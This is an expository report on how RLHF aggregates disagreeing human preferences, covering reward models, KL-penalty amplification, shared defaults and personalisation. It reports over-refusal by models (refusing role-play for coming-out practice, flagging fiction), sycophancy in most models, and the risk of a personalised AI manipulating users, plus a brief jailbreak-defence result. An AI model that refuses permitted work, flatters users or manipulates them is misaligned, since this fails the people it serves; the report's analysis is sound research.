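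A model that maximises average reward can still serve a group badly. In another example, a third of users strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and a third mildly favour medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons against either, so they rank first under Borda count. A model tuned towards the average would divide its output mainly between long and short summaries, and many users would get the opposite of what they wanted.

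### Contested pairs in real reward models

The Borda theorem assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model is a neural network that must score answers it has never seen, so the score of one answer affects the scores of others with similar features. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, this dependence can make the best-fitting model rank two answers in the opposite order to the one every annotator chose.

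The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2024 scored contested pairs of answers much as they scored agreed ones. The models were based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested on 500 held-out pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One model, fitted to HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings on a five-point scale, separated the answers by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.22 when they disagreed. The gap was 1.34 where some annotators strongly preferred one answer and some strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 where most annotators considered the pair a tie. The model therefore separated contested pairs slightly less than agreed ones, but much more than the split among annotators would justify.

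Training on every annotator's label made the Bradley-Terry models less confident overall but did not help them distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. On agreed pairs from MultiPref, the average probability that the model assigned to its preferred answer fell from 79% to 67%, and on ties it fell from 66% to 58%. Zhang and colleagues treated a small score gap as a sign of disagreement and measured how often a strongly contested pair had a smaller gap than an agreed one. Guessing would give 50%. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 44% and 49%, and those trained on every label did about as badly as those trained on majority verdicts. Two larger public reward models scored 49% and 40%.

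Language models that act as judges behave similarly. On MultiPref, a judge declared a winner in 73.1% of agreed cases and 73.8% of contested ones. On HelpSteer2, the rates were 64.6% and 57.3%, respectively.

These results go beyond what the theorem predicts. If each answer's score could be set freely and there were enough labels, a pair that splits annotators 60–40 would have a small gap in the absence of other candidates. Generalisation is the likely explanation. If annotators favour detailed answers overall, a network learns to reward detail, even in a pair where people disagree about whether detail is better. Some of the loss then comes from how the network extends pooled judgements to new answers, which keeping every vote does not prevent.

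A reward model could preserve some sign of disagreement by giving each answer a range of scores instead of one. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this *distributional preference learning*. In one version, the model predicts a mean and a variance for each answer, and training fits both to the recorded choices. They tested it on the HH dataset by hiding whether each comparison was about helpfulness or harmlessness. The text could explain 0.89 of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method thus detected a conflict in the combined data without labels identifying it.

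They then used the ranges to guard against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. With another version of the method, judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The same caution could work against minority tastes, because an answer that a few people love and many dislike also has a wide range and would score low.

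Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more openly than most preferences do. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, it identified contested pairs only slightly better than chance, at 55% and 57%. It predicted annotators' choices with 53% and 57% accuracy, compared with 65–68% for ordinary Bradley-Terry models. The researchers' own version, which also learns from ties and from how strongly annotators prefer an answer, matched the Bradley-Terry models' accuracy and raised detection of contested pairs to 62% and 58%. Reward models can therefore learn where people disagree, but so far only to a limited extent.

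### Disagreement and noise

A defender of averaging can reply that annotators get tired, misread answers and miss errors. If such mistakes explain most disagreement, pooling is the right response, because the mistakes cancel out and the shared preference remains. The favourable theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues supports this when mistakes affect all answers alike. It does not cover mistakes concentrated in some answers, such as overlooking errors in long replies.

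One judgement per person can't show whether a split comes from indecision or from two opposed camps, because both can produce the same result, as with the necklace votes. Asking the same people again would help distinguish them. In a 50–50 split, a person's two verdicts on a pair will match half of the time if everyone chooses at random, and always if there are two fixed camps. In a 60–40 split, random verdicts will match 52% of the time. People may remember their first answer, so a better test is whether their choices on other prompts show the same taste. For example, someone who prefers short answers should keep choosing them. Datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment make such checks possible because they link many judgements to each person.

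Other evidence is less direct. Zhang and colleagues found that length plays a part in more disagreements than errors do, but they judged this by reading the answers themselves. They did not ask the annotators, who may have chosen a long answer for some other reason. The researchers also agreed with each other only moderately.

The strength of people's preferences suggests that they aren't simply indifferent. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator strongly preferred one answer while at least one other strongly preferred the opposite answer. Indifferent people should rarely disagree this strongly, although people who miss a serious error might. These pairs make up a little over a quarter of the contested ones in MultiPref and almost two-thirds in HelpSteer2. However, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators flipped many majority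 verdicts on harm, which shows that noise can be large enough to change the result.

Some disagreement comes from unclear prompts rather than noise or differing tastes. Unclear prompts played a part in 20% of the contested MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined and 22% of those from HelpSteer2. One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, and the other imitated its command line. The person who wrote the prompt presumably knew which she wanted, but the annotators had to guess. A model could ask her, but the automated judge that Zhang and colleagues tested would discourage this. On a separate set of unclear prompts, the judge gave clarifying questions an average of 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for answers that covered several interpretations.

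## The view that optimisation turns a majority into near-unanimity

A reward model can record a 60–40 split exactly, and the language model tuned on it can still give the majority's answer almost every time. On this view, most of the damage happens after reward learning, in the last step of training. Better data and scores would not prevent it, because the scores already reflect the minority's 40%.

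### The arithmetic of amplification

Suppose a share *p* of annotators prefer answer A, the rest prefer B, and the base model gives the two equal odds, as in the necklace example. The rewards differ by the logarithm of the annotators' odds, so the tuned model's odds are the annotators' odds raised to the power β:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta}$$

The table shows how often the tuned model would give answer A.

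| Annotators who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 98.6% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.998% | over 99.9999% |

If 1,000 people asked the question in the second row at β = 10, about 17 would get the answer that 400 of them prefer. With a 90–10 split and β = 5, the minority's answer appears about once in 59,000 responses. Without the KL penalty, the model would always give the majority's answer, even if the majority were only 51%.

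*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best model under a KL penalty gives some probability to every answer the base model could give, so the minority's answer never quite disappears. It concludes that the penalty prevents *mode collapse*, in which a model's output shrinks to one or a few answers. But the theorem would still hold if the minority's answer appeared once in 59,000 responses, and few users would ever see it.

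Base models rarely start from equal odds. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer answer B, but the base model gives it 90% of the time. At β = 1, the tuned model gives A only 14% of the time, and A doesn't become the more common answer until β passes 5.4. Reproducing the 60–40 split would take a β of about 6.4, compared with 1 when the starting odds are equal. Since developers normally use one β for all prompts, no setting can reproduce the annotators' split on every prompt.

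### Preference collapse and matching regularisation

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *preference collapse* for cases where a tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. The paper stresses that this can happen even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

Strong optimisation is one cause of near-unanimity. Xiao and colleagues note that at β = 10 (0.1 in their notation), a preference above 70% becomes a probability above 99%. By the formula above, a preference of 61.3% is enough. A lopsided base model is another cause, because the KL penalty passes its imbalance on to the tuned model even at β = 1. In tests with two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the researchers drew pairs of responses to the same prompt and found that the base model often assigned one a far higher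 probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences between them were more even.

However, this comparison is between exact texts, and a text's probability tends to shrink exponentially with its length. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains part of the imbalance. Even if the model usually writes long answers about the necklace, any particular 356-word answer could be much less probable than a particular 53-word one, because there are so many more possible long answers. A large gap in probability between two texts is therefore weak evidence that a model rarely gives one kind of answer.

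Xiao and colleagues propose to replace the KL penalty with a term *R*(π) that makes the tuned model reproduce the reward model's preferences. The target is a probability proportional to exp(*r*) for each response, which turns a 60–40 vote into a 60–40 split in the output. At the optimum, every response must satisfy

$$r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) + \lambda = 0$$

where λ is a constant that keeps the probabilities adding up to one. In the target distribution, *r* equals ln π plus a constant. Substituting this shows that the derivative of π*R*(π) must be −ln π plus a constant, and integrating gives *R*(π) = −ln π, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The new objective, called *preference matching*, is to maximise

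$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \ln \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The average of −ln π is the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. The matching objective is the standard training objective at β = 1 without the ln π_base term, which gives a bonus to responses that were already probable under the base model.

The bonus also keeps the text readable. When Xiao and colleagues removed the base model from the objective, OPT-1.3B's *perplexity*, which is roughly how improbable each word is on average, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. They therefore apply matching only to responses whose probability under the base model is above a threshold, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. This restores natural text, but matching doesn't protect a minority answer that the base model almost never writes, because its probability is below the threshold.

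They tested this conditional version on Anthropic's HH dataset. Their main measure is how far the tuned model's odds between two responses are from the reward model's preference between them, so zero is a perfect match. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B at β = 1, using the threshold that gave the best match.

| | Standard RLHF | Conditional matching |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the reward model's preferences | 2.23 | 1.57 |
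| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| Average response length | 108 | 254 |

The divergence fell by about 30%, but entropy fell too, and responses more than doubled in length. So the model's odds moved closer to the reward model's preferences without its output becoming more varied. For OPT-1.3B, the divergence at β = 1 fell from 1.17 to 0.89. The largest improvement in the paper, from 1.16 to 0.68, came at β = 10, but there the researchers multiplied the reward differences by ten before the comparison, so the model was matching a sharpened version of the preferences. They argue that this scaling can correct an imperfect reward model, but it makes the result weak evidence that minority preferences were represented proportionally.

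Even perfect matching would satisfy fewer users on the first try than always giving the majority's preferred answer. If 60% of users want the long necklace answer, 40% want the short one, and the model cannot tell them apart, a matched model gives 52% of users what they want on the first try (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always wrote the long answer would satisfy 60%. Matching helps users who try again. Someone who wants the short answer would need 2.5 attempts on average, compared with 59 at β = 10. Matching also helps when a user needs to know how opinion is split. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that needs to know whether its customers are split 90–10 or 20–80 when deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish.

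### Why training settles on a few answers

If narrowing were a flaw in how developers carry out the optimisation, more computing power or better algorithms might remove it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself often has a narrow solution, so a perfectly trained model would be narrow too. They take the exact solution from the first section of this report and compare any two answers *a* and *b*:

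$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b)} + \beta\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

A reward gap of 0.1 corresponds to a vote of about 52.5% to 47.5%. If two answers start out equally likely, this gap makes the favoured answer 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 10. At β = 1,000, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used setting, the favoured answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

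When two answers have the same reward, the last term is zero and the odds between them stay at their starting value, however hard the developer optimises. In tasks such as mathematics, every correct solution usually earns the same reward, so a rare correct solution stays just as rare relative to a common one.

GX-Chen and colleagues illustrated the problem by training Qwen2.5-3B, another small open model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for both. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up with a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula can't fully explain this, since equal rewards should have preserved the starting odds, and no run should have come to favour 2. Some of the collapse probably came from the training process, which reinforces an answer more often if it happens to come up more often early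 on.

Changing the type of penalty doesn't solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues tried measuring the divergence between the tuned and base models in each direction, and either version could give a narrow or a varied result, depending on the penalty's strength. Xiao and colleagues prove that the bias they identify remains under a broad family of alternatives to the KL divergence.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Xiao and colleagues attribute the bias to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to reward maximisation and describes the penalty as only opposing it. The formula is consistent with both explanations. Its first term carries over the base model's imbalance, which is what Xiao and colleagues object to, and its second term amplifies differences in reward. Weakening the penalty reduces the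 first effect but increases the second. The 2026 paper proposes dividing each answer's reward by its current probability, so that the model ends up giving answers in proportion to their rewards.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different remedy, *mode anchored reward augmentation* (MARA). It sets a quality threshold and adjusts the rewards of all answers above that threshold to cancel the base model's bias toward some of them, so that all good answers become equally likely. With MARA, many runs in the 1-or-2 test produced the two numbers about equally often.

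They also ran a more realistic test, tuning Qwen3-1.7B on real users' prompts with a reward model. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.01 before training and 3.96 and 3.88 after two ordinary training methods, a difference within the margin of error. A measure of variety in meaning fell more clearly, from 0.220 to about 0.193. Two versions of MARA raised the number of distinct kinds to 4.14 and 4.62 and scored higher with a second reward model, but variety in meaning stayed low, at 0.186 and 0.193. The narrowing was much milder than the exponential formula might suggest, perhaps because training stopped well short of the optimum.

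### Other sources of narrowing

Supervised training can narrow a model, as preference optimisation can, because a model trained to imitate one fixed answer per prompt does best by giving that answer every time. When Dierking and colleagues trained models by imitation on answers that all took the same side of a cultural-value question, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. Researchers who compare only the original model with the finished assistant could therefore blame RLHF for narrowing that imitation caused. To separate the two effects, they would need to measure variety after each stage.

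*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of favouring some answers over others. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers that people had written and voted on in online forums. One condition weighted every answer to a question equally, and the others gave more weight to either the popular or the unpopular answers. The more unequal the weights, the less probability the trained models gave to other answers that people had written. This happened whether the weights favoured popular or unpopular answers, and assigning the same weights at random reduced the probability at least as much. The loss therefore came from unequal weighting, whether or not the weights reflected anyone's preferences. However, what declined was the models' resemblance to what people write, and people may not want an assistant to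 write as they do.

Annotators could add a bias of their own if they favour text that sounds typical. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward includes a bonus of *a* × ln π_base for being probable under the base model. The tuned probabilities are then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1 + a\beta}$$

With *a* = 0.1 and β = 10, tuning squares the starting odds. An answer the base model gave 80% of the time would rise to 94%, although nobody thinks it is better than the alternative. If annotators have such a bias, collecting more comparisons would not remove it, because the bonus would be part of what they reward.

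Yuan and colleagues tested the related idea that people prefer the responses that most resemble human writing. In three preference datasets the relationship was weak, and among responses of similar length it disappeared or reversed. People may still prefer typical text, since a response can be typical of AI assistants without resembling human writing. A direct test would compare answers of equal quality to which the base model assigns different probabilities.

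### When concentration is desirable

The same amplification is useful when the minority is wrong. If 10% of annotators overlook a factual error, tuning at β = 5 almost eliminates the faulty answer, while a model that matched the annotators' preferences perfectly would give it one time in ten. Dierking and colleagues describe narrowing as the intended effect of this kind of training, which is meant to make good behaviour reliable. Xiao and colleagues accept the point and ask for matching only on prompts with no single correct answer. The objection to amplification therefore applies only where several answers are legitimate.

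A developer can't tell from a record of which answer won whether the loser was wrong or just less popular. One way to find out is to ask annotators whether the answer they rejected would also have been acceptable. Someone who spotted a factual error should say no, but someone who just prefers short answers about necklaces may well say yes. Another way is to show annotators a reliable source or a worked solution and have them judge again. Disagreement over a miscalculated sum should then mostly disappear, while disagreement over length should remain.

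Neither check would settle a dispute over whether a model should answer a risky request. Each side may find the other's answer unacceptable even when they agree on the facts, so someone still has to decide which answers count as legitimate. Dierking and colleagues decided this before their experiments by choosing questions about everyday decisions that people with different values could reasonably answer differently.

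Once a developer has made the decision, they need not apply strong optimisation equally to everything. Only the product of β and the reward gap affects the odds, so training could keep large gaps between right and wrong answers while shrinking the gaps between acceptable ones. MARA works roughly like this, but the result depends on where the threshold is set. GX-Chen and colleagues set it at an upper percentile of the reward model's scores in their test on real users' prompts. With a reward model trained on pooled judgements, an answer that a minority loves and most annotators dislike would probably fall below that threshold.

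## The view that one shared default is acceptable

A model has to choose how to respond when a user doesn't say what kind of answer they want. Someone who asks for code may want a full explanation or only code that runs, and the model often can't tell which. A developer can accept that tuning favours the majority and still consider one shared default reasonable, as long as users who want something else can ask for it.

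In the necklace example, always writing the long answer satisfies more users on the first try than matching the 60–40 split does. So if instructions work, fewer people have to type them under the one-sided default.

### Defaults that users can override

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, develops this idea in detail. It ranks instructions by authority, starting with OpenAI's own fixed rules, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then those from users. Guidelines, which cover most matters of style, come last. By default, a model should be clear, direct and professional, and sound more like a colleague than a close friend. Context alone can override a guideline, so if a user opens with "yooooooooo", the model should reply just as casually. OpenAI's summaries of two later updates, from December 2025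 and August 2026, don't mention any change to this ranking.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls a default the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. It defends defaults mainly because they let people predict what a model will do without writing full instructions each time. OpenAI treats the defaults for truthfulness and objectivity more strictly than those for style. Only an explicit instruction can override them, so a hint in the conversation should not change the model's account of the facts.

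OpenAI's staff wrote these defaults, so they aren't simply an average of annotators' preferences. The company trains its models to follow them but acknowledges that the models don't yet fully do so, partly because training sometimes teaches conflicting behaviour by accident. A model's actual default may therefore differ from the written one, and pooling annotators' judgements could be one reason.

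The ranking also limits what users can change, because a developer's instruction overrides a user's when they conflict. OpenAI expects competition to discourage developers from restricting users too much. But competition protects common preferences better than rare ones, since a company loses few customers by ignoring a rare one.

ChatGPT users can save some of their preferences. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe settings for the model's base style and tone, warmth and emoji use, and users can also write custom instructions that apply to every conversation. Claude and Gemini also let users save standing instructions.

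Saved settings are useful because most people probably disagree with the default on something. Suppose there are five independent choices of style, such as length and formality, and 70% of users agree with the default on each. Then 17% of users (0.7⁵) would agree with it on all five, and the average user would have to override 1.5 of them. About one user in 400 would disagree on all five and, without saved settings, would have to give five instructions in every new conversation.

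However, defaults change, and a user who was happy with one may dislike the next. In the first five months of 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT's everyday model more conversational, then more measured, then less likely to end with teasers, and finally less likely to use long answers and bullet points. In January it also shortened GPT-5.2's default reasoning time because it found that most users preferred faster responses. The same update accidentally shortened reasoning for users who had explicitly chosen more of it through the "Extended" setting. OpenAI restored that setting 25 days later.

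### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in ChatGPT when OpenAI introduced it in August 2025. Paying users could still choose from a menu of models, but only among versions of GPT-5, according to OpenAI's launch notes. Many users protested, often because they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API at that point.

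A defender of shared defaults can point out that when OpenAI misjudged what users wanted, they complained and it gave them an alternative within days. But the protest worked because many people wanted the same thing. A few people with an unusual preference would have had much less influence, and users who didn't pay got nothing back. Users can also override a default by choosing another model only as long as the company offers that model.

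It is unclear whether GPT-5 could have satisfied these users if they had described the style they missed. Some may not have known how to describe it, because people can recognise a style they like without being able to turn it into an instruction. A setting labelled "warmth" may not capture what they liked either.

### Norms suited to a role

Another defence of shared behaviour rejects average preferences as a target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. They argue that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on these standards. A librarian works under norms of this kind. She helps readers find books that she and most of the town dislike, because that is her job.

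Such a norm can protect minorities in a way that pooled votes can't. People who prefer secular answers might still agree that an assistant should give a religious answer to someone who asks for one. Annotators who applied that standard would reward a requested religious answer whatever their own beliefs. The argument therefore supports a shared standard, but not tuning a model on whatever annotators like.

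It is difficult to get the people affected by a shared default to agree to it. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose changes to the *Model Spec*, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that staff from several departments approve the final version. It also uses public feedback, including some from efforts to gather democratic input. Outsiders can therefore comment on the norms, but OpenAI still decides which ones to adopt.

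The survey answers Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed suggest which norms might win agreement. PRISM's participants imagined giving an AI model principles it would always follow. They described, in two to five sentences, the traits it should have and the behaviour they didn't want. One researcher coded the answers, which averaged 40 words, using a list of values based on a theory that psychologists have used across many cultures, and recorded whether each participant wanted a value, rejected it or had mixed feelings. The table shows how many participants were in each category for six of the values.

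| Value | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Politeness | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| Customisation | 183 | 3 | 17 |
| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Safety restrictions | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users, or being biased | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Almost nobody objected to politeness, and few people wanted a model that pushes its own opinions, so an assistant's role could include norms on both without much controversy. A norm on human-like behaviour would be harder to set, because some participants wanted to feel that they were talking to a real person, while others found the idea creepy or feared that AI would replace human relationships. OpenAI's choice of a friendly colleague is a compromise that may be too cold for some and too familiar for others.

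People can also agree on a word but disagree about what it requires. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read a sample of PRISM conversations and found a participant who had asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. That participant might well endorse a norm of truthfulness.

The survey is a limited guide to norms. Participants wrote down what came to mind, so the half who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. The coding scheme also left out detailed requests about brevity and language style, so the study can't show how much people disagree about answer length, one of the main sources of disagreement among annotators.

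### Flattery, profiling and isolation

A model that learns what each user likes could exploit that knowledge. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues for personalisation but describes this danger at length. A system that knows a person's values and emotional weaknesses could work out which arguments would persuade her. Over time, it could shift her preferences towards whatever benefits the company that runs it. It could infer her politics or health from apparently harmless details, such as how she likes answers phrased. It could also keep showing her views she already holds, making her less likely to reconsider them.

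A shared default reduces some of these risks because the model needs no profile of the user. It also makes a model easier to audit, since an inspector can check one pattern of behaviour instead of millions. According to the position paper, however, a system can adapt its style while keeping the same commitments to accuracy and safety for everyone. Kirk, who led the PRISM study, and others have proposed a similar compromise, "personalisation within bounds". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe it as letting people adapt a model to their liking unless this breaks certain community values or rules.

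The risk of flattery is a weaker reason to prefer pooled training, because pooled training can produce flattery too. If most annotators like a model that agrees with them, averaging their judgements will reward agreement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that researchers have found sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, in most models. They examined 50 PRISM conversations and found that, of the 12 responses that made factual claims, nine contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it shows how people who value truth can reward inaccurate answers without noticing.

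The opposite of isolation, everyone coming to think alike, may also be harmful. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. The paper presents this as a sign that aggregated training suppresses diverse views. That conclusion needs more evidence, because a developer's written rule telling a model to stay neutral on politics could have the same effect.

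How much profiling is involved depends on how a model learns what someone wants. A user who writes "two sentences, please" reveals very little about herself. A system that infers from months of her conversations that she likes short answers may learn much more. This objection is therefore a reason to prefer a default that users override themselves over a model that adapts automatically. Users differ on how much profiling they would accept. One PRISM participant wanted AI to know what they did online so that its suggestions would match, while another wanted it never to change its behaviour based on their interactions.

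The position paper says that users should be able to see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, and that preferences they state should take precedence over preferences it infers. An advocate of shared defaults could accept these safeguards and still disagree with the paper about whether users should have to state their preferences in the first place. The paper describes this requirement as an unnecessary burden, particularly for people who must repeat the same instructions because the default rarely suits them.

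### Preferences that a model should not serve in full

The formal definition of a coverage gap applies equally to a preference for poetry in dialect and a preference for bomb-making instructions. Both may be far from anything in the training data, but few people would want a developer to close the second gap. OpenAI therefore has rules that neither users nor developers can override, mostly to prevent catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and illegal conduct.

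*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* also accepts fixed limits. It would let models adapt their style, tone and length freely, but would require safeguards for sensitive or value-laden topics. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm would stay the same whatever a user wanted. Although the paper argues for personalisation, it gives users less freedom over accuracy than OpenAI's policy, which relies on defaults but lets users explicitly override the default of truthfulness.

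It is harder to decide which requests count as harmful. Of the PRISM participants who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% rejected them. Some of the critics opposed limits on hate speech or saw restrictions as censorship. Others described restrictions that seemed to be misapplied. One said a model had flagged their own fiction. Another wanted to practise coming out to a transphobic parent and was frustrated when a model refused to play the parent. A cautious model might mistake that unusual request for a request for abuse.

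In its guidance, OpenAI tries to limit the harm from such mistakes through what it calls safe completion. A model that can't fulfil a whole request should usually explain why briefly and help with the permissible part. This could give a novelist most of a scene instead of a refusal, but it would do little for someone whose request the model had misread as harmful, because the model may withhold the part she needs.

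About 3% of the PRISM participants wanted a model that would form some kind of relationship with them. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to the *Model Spec* that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Users can't override this section because it belongs to the highest level of authority. Under this rule, a model can still be friendly, but it should not fully satisfy someone who wants it to replace human company.

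Whether the rule is justified depends on how much harm such reliance does, not on how many people want it, since a common preference can be harmful and most rare ones are not. Harmful preferences are a good reason to refuse some requests, but they don't excuse poor service for people who want religious consolation, technical detail or a two-sentence answer.

### Whether stating a preference is enough

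If hundreds of millions of people already use these models and most seem satisfied, the gains from personalisation may not be worth the trouble. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* answers that satisfied users have nothing to compare their model with, and that a high average can hide a poorly served minority. Both points are sound, but neither shows how many people are poorly served. The paper also claims that personalisation would help minorities without making service worse for anyone else. Its main evidence is that personalised models outperformed ordinary ones by 15–30% on the LaMP benchmark. Some users could still be worse off despite an average gain of that size, and the figure doesn't account for the drawbacks of profiling users.

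Survey participants' descriptions of what they want give some support to defaults that users can override. Participants wrote, for example, that a model should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". They had been invited to say how the model should behave in different contexts, so it is hard to know how many would have made such distinctions unprompted. Still, a person who writes this way accepts that other users may want something else and should have to ask for it.

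For this to work, users have to know they can ask and be able to describe what they want, and the model has to comply. In the necklace example, suppose only half of these requests succeed. The table compares a model that always gives the long answer by default with one that matches the 60–40 split, assuming everyone who gets the wrong answer asks once for the other.

| Share of users who get what they want | Always long by default | Matches the 60–40 split |
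|---|---|---|
| People who want the long answer | 100% | 80% |
| People who want the short answer | 50% | 70% |
| All users | 80% | 76% |

The one-sided default still serves more people overall, but half of the minority don't get the answer they want. If every request succeeded, both models would serve everyone, and the one-sided default would need fewer requests. A developer who looked only at overall satisfaction would choose that default in either case and might not notice that requests were failing.

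Users who ask for something other than the default may not always get it. The position paper argues that prompts can change a model's surface behaviour but can't easily change how it reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that training can't cover every situation that arises in real use, and unusual requests are the ones it is most likely to miss. The case for a shared default therefore depends on users getting what they ask for, with answers as good as those to more common requests, and no policy document can establish that they do.

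## How far models' default answers leave groups out

A model's default answers suit some groups better than others. An answer may express opinions or be written in a style that few members of a group share, or it may be less accurate when a member of that group asks. Researchers have found both problems, though mostly in models that developers have since replaced. Few of the studies can show whether preference tuning caused them.

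### Opinions in American surveys

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The models came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and five had gone through tuning on human feedback. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option and compared these probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups. They scored similarity on each question as

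$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

and averaged the results. *N* is the number of options. *W*, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much probability would have to move along the answer scale, and how far, to turn one set of answers into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

On most topics, the models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' answers differ from Republicans' on climate change. All nine models were a poor match for people aged 65 and over, Mormons and widowed people. The table shows scores by political outlook for an OpenAI base model and a feedback-tuned one.

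| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The tuned model scores lower for every group, but its answers aren't necessarily worse. Suppose a group splits 40–30–20–10 across four options. A model that gives each option a 25% probability scores 0.83, while a model that always picks the group's favourite option scores 0.67. So a base model can look representative because its answers are close to random, and a tuned model can score badly because of preference collapse. Preference collapse probably explains part of the drop, since text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

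The drop was about twice as large for very conservative people as for very liberal people, which is better evidence that some groups lost out. AI21's j1-grande leaned in a similar direction, with little general drop. Its feedback-tuned version scored 0.778 for very conservative people, down from 0.805, while the score for very liberal people barely changed (0.780 and 0.782). Santurkar and colleagues also found that tuned models shifted towards the views of educated and wealthy people. But the lean depended on the topic, and OpenAI's generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion.

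These comparisons can't isolate the effect of tuning. The companies had published incomplete descriptions of their models, so a base model and its tuned counterpart may have differed in other ways too.

### Dialects, languages and countries

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested open models released at successive stages of training. The nine models were the Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B base models, three versions after supervised training on example answers, and four after preference tuning.

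The dialect test used transcripts of Taboo, a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the model had to guess the word from the conversation. The base models did about equally badly on all three dialects, with accuracy of around 5% for Llama and 8% for Mistral. Supervised training raised accuracy on all three, but most on American English. The table shows the gains for two supervised versions of Mistral, in percentage points.

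| Model after supervised training | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Across all the models, the gap between dialects grew from about one point before tuning to as much as 17.1 points after it. Preference tuning added little to this gap. It significantly raised accuracy on American English from Mistral SFT to Zephyr, but the changes from OpenChat to Starling were not significant.

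So most of the dialect gap appeared when the models learned to imitate example answers, before preference tuning began. Even that stage may have revealed a gap instead of creating one. The base models may already have understood American English better, but a model that guesses only 8% of the words correctly has little room to do worse on one dialect than another. The transcripts also record different conversations, some of which may have been harder to follow.

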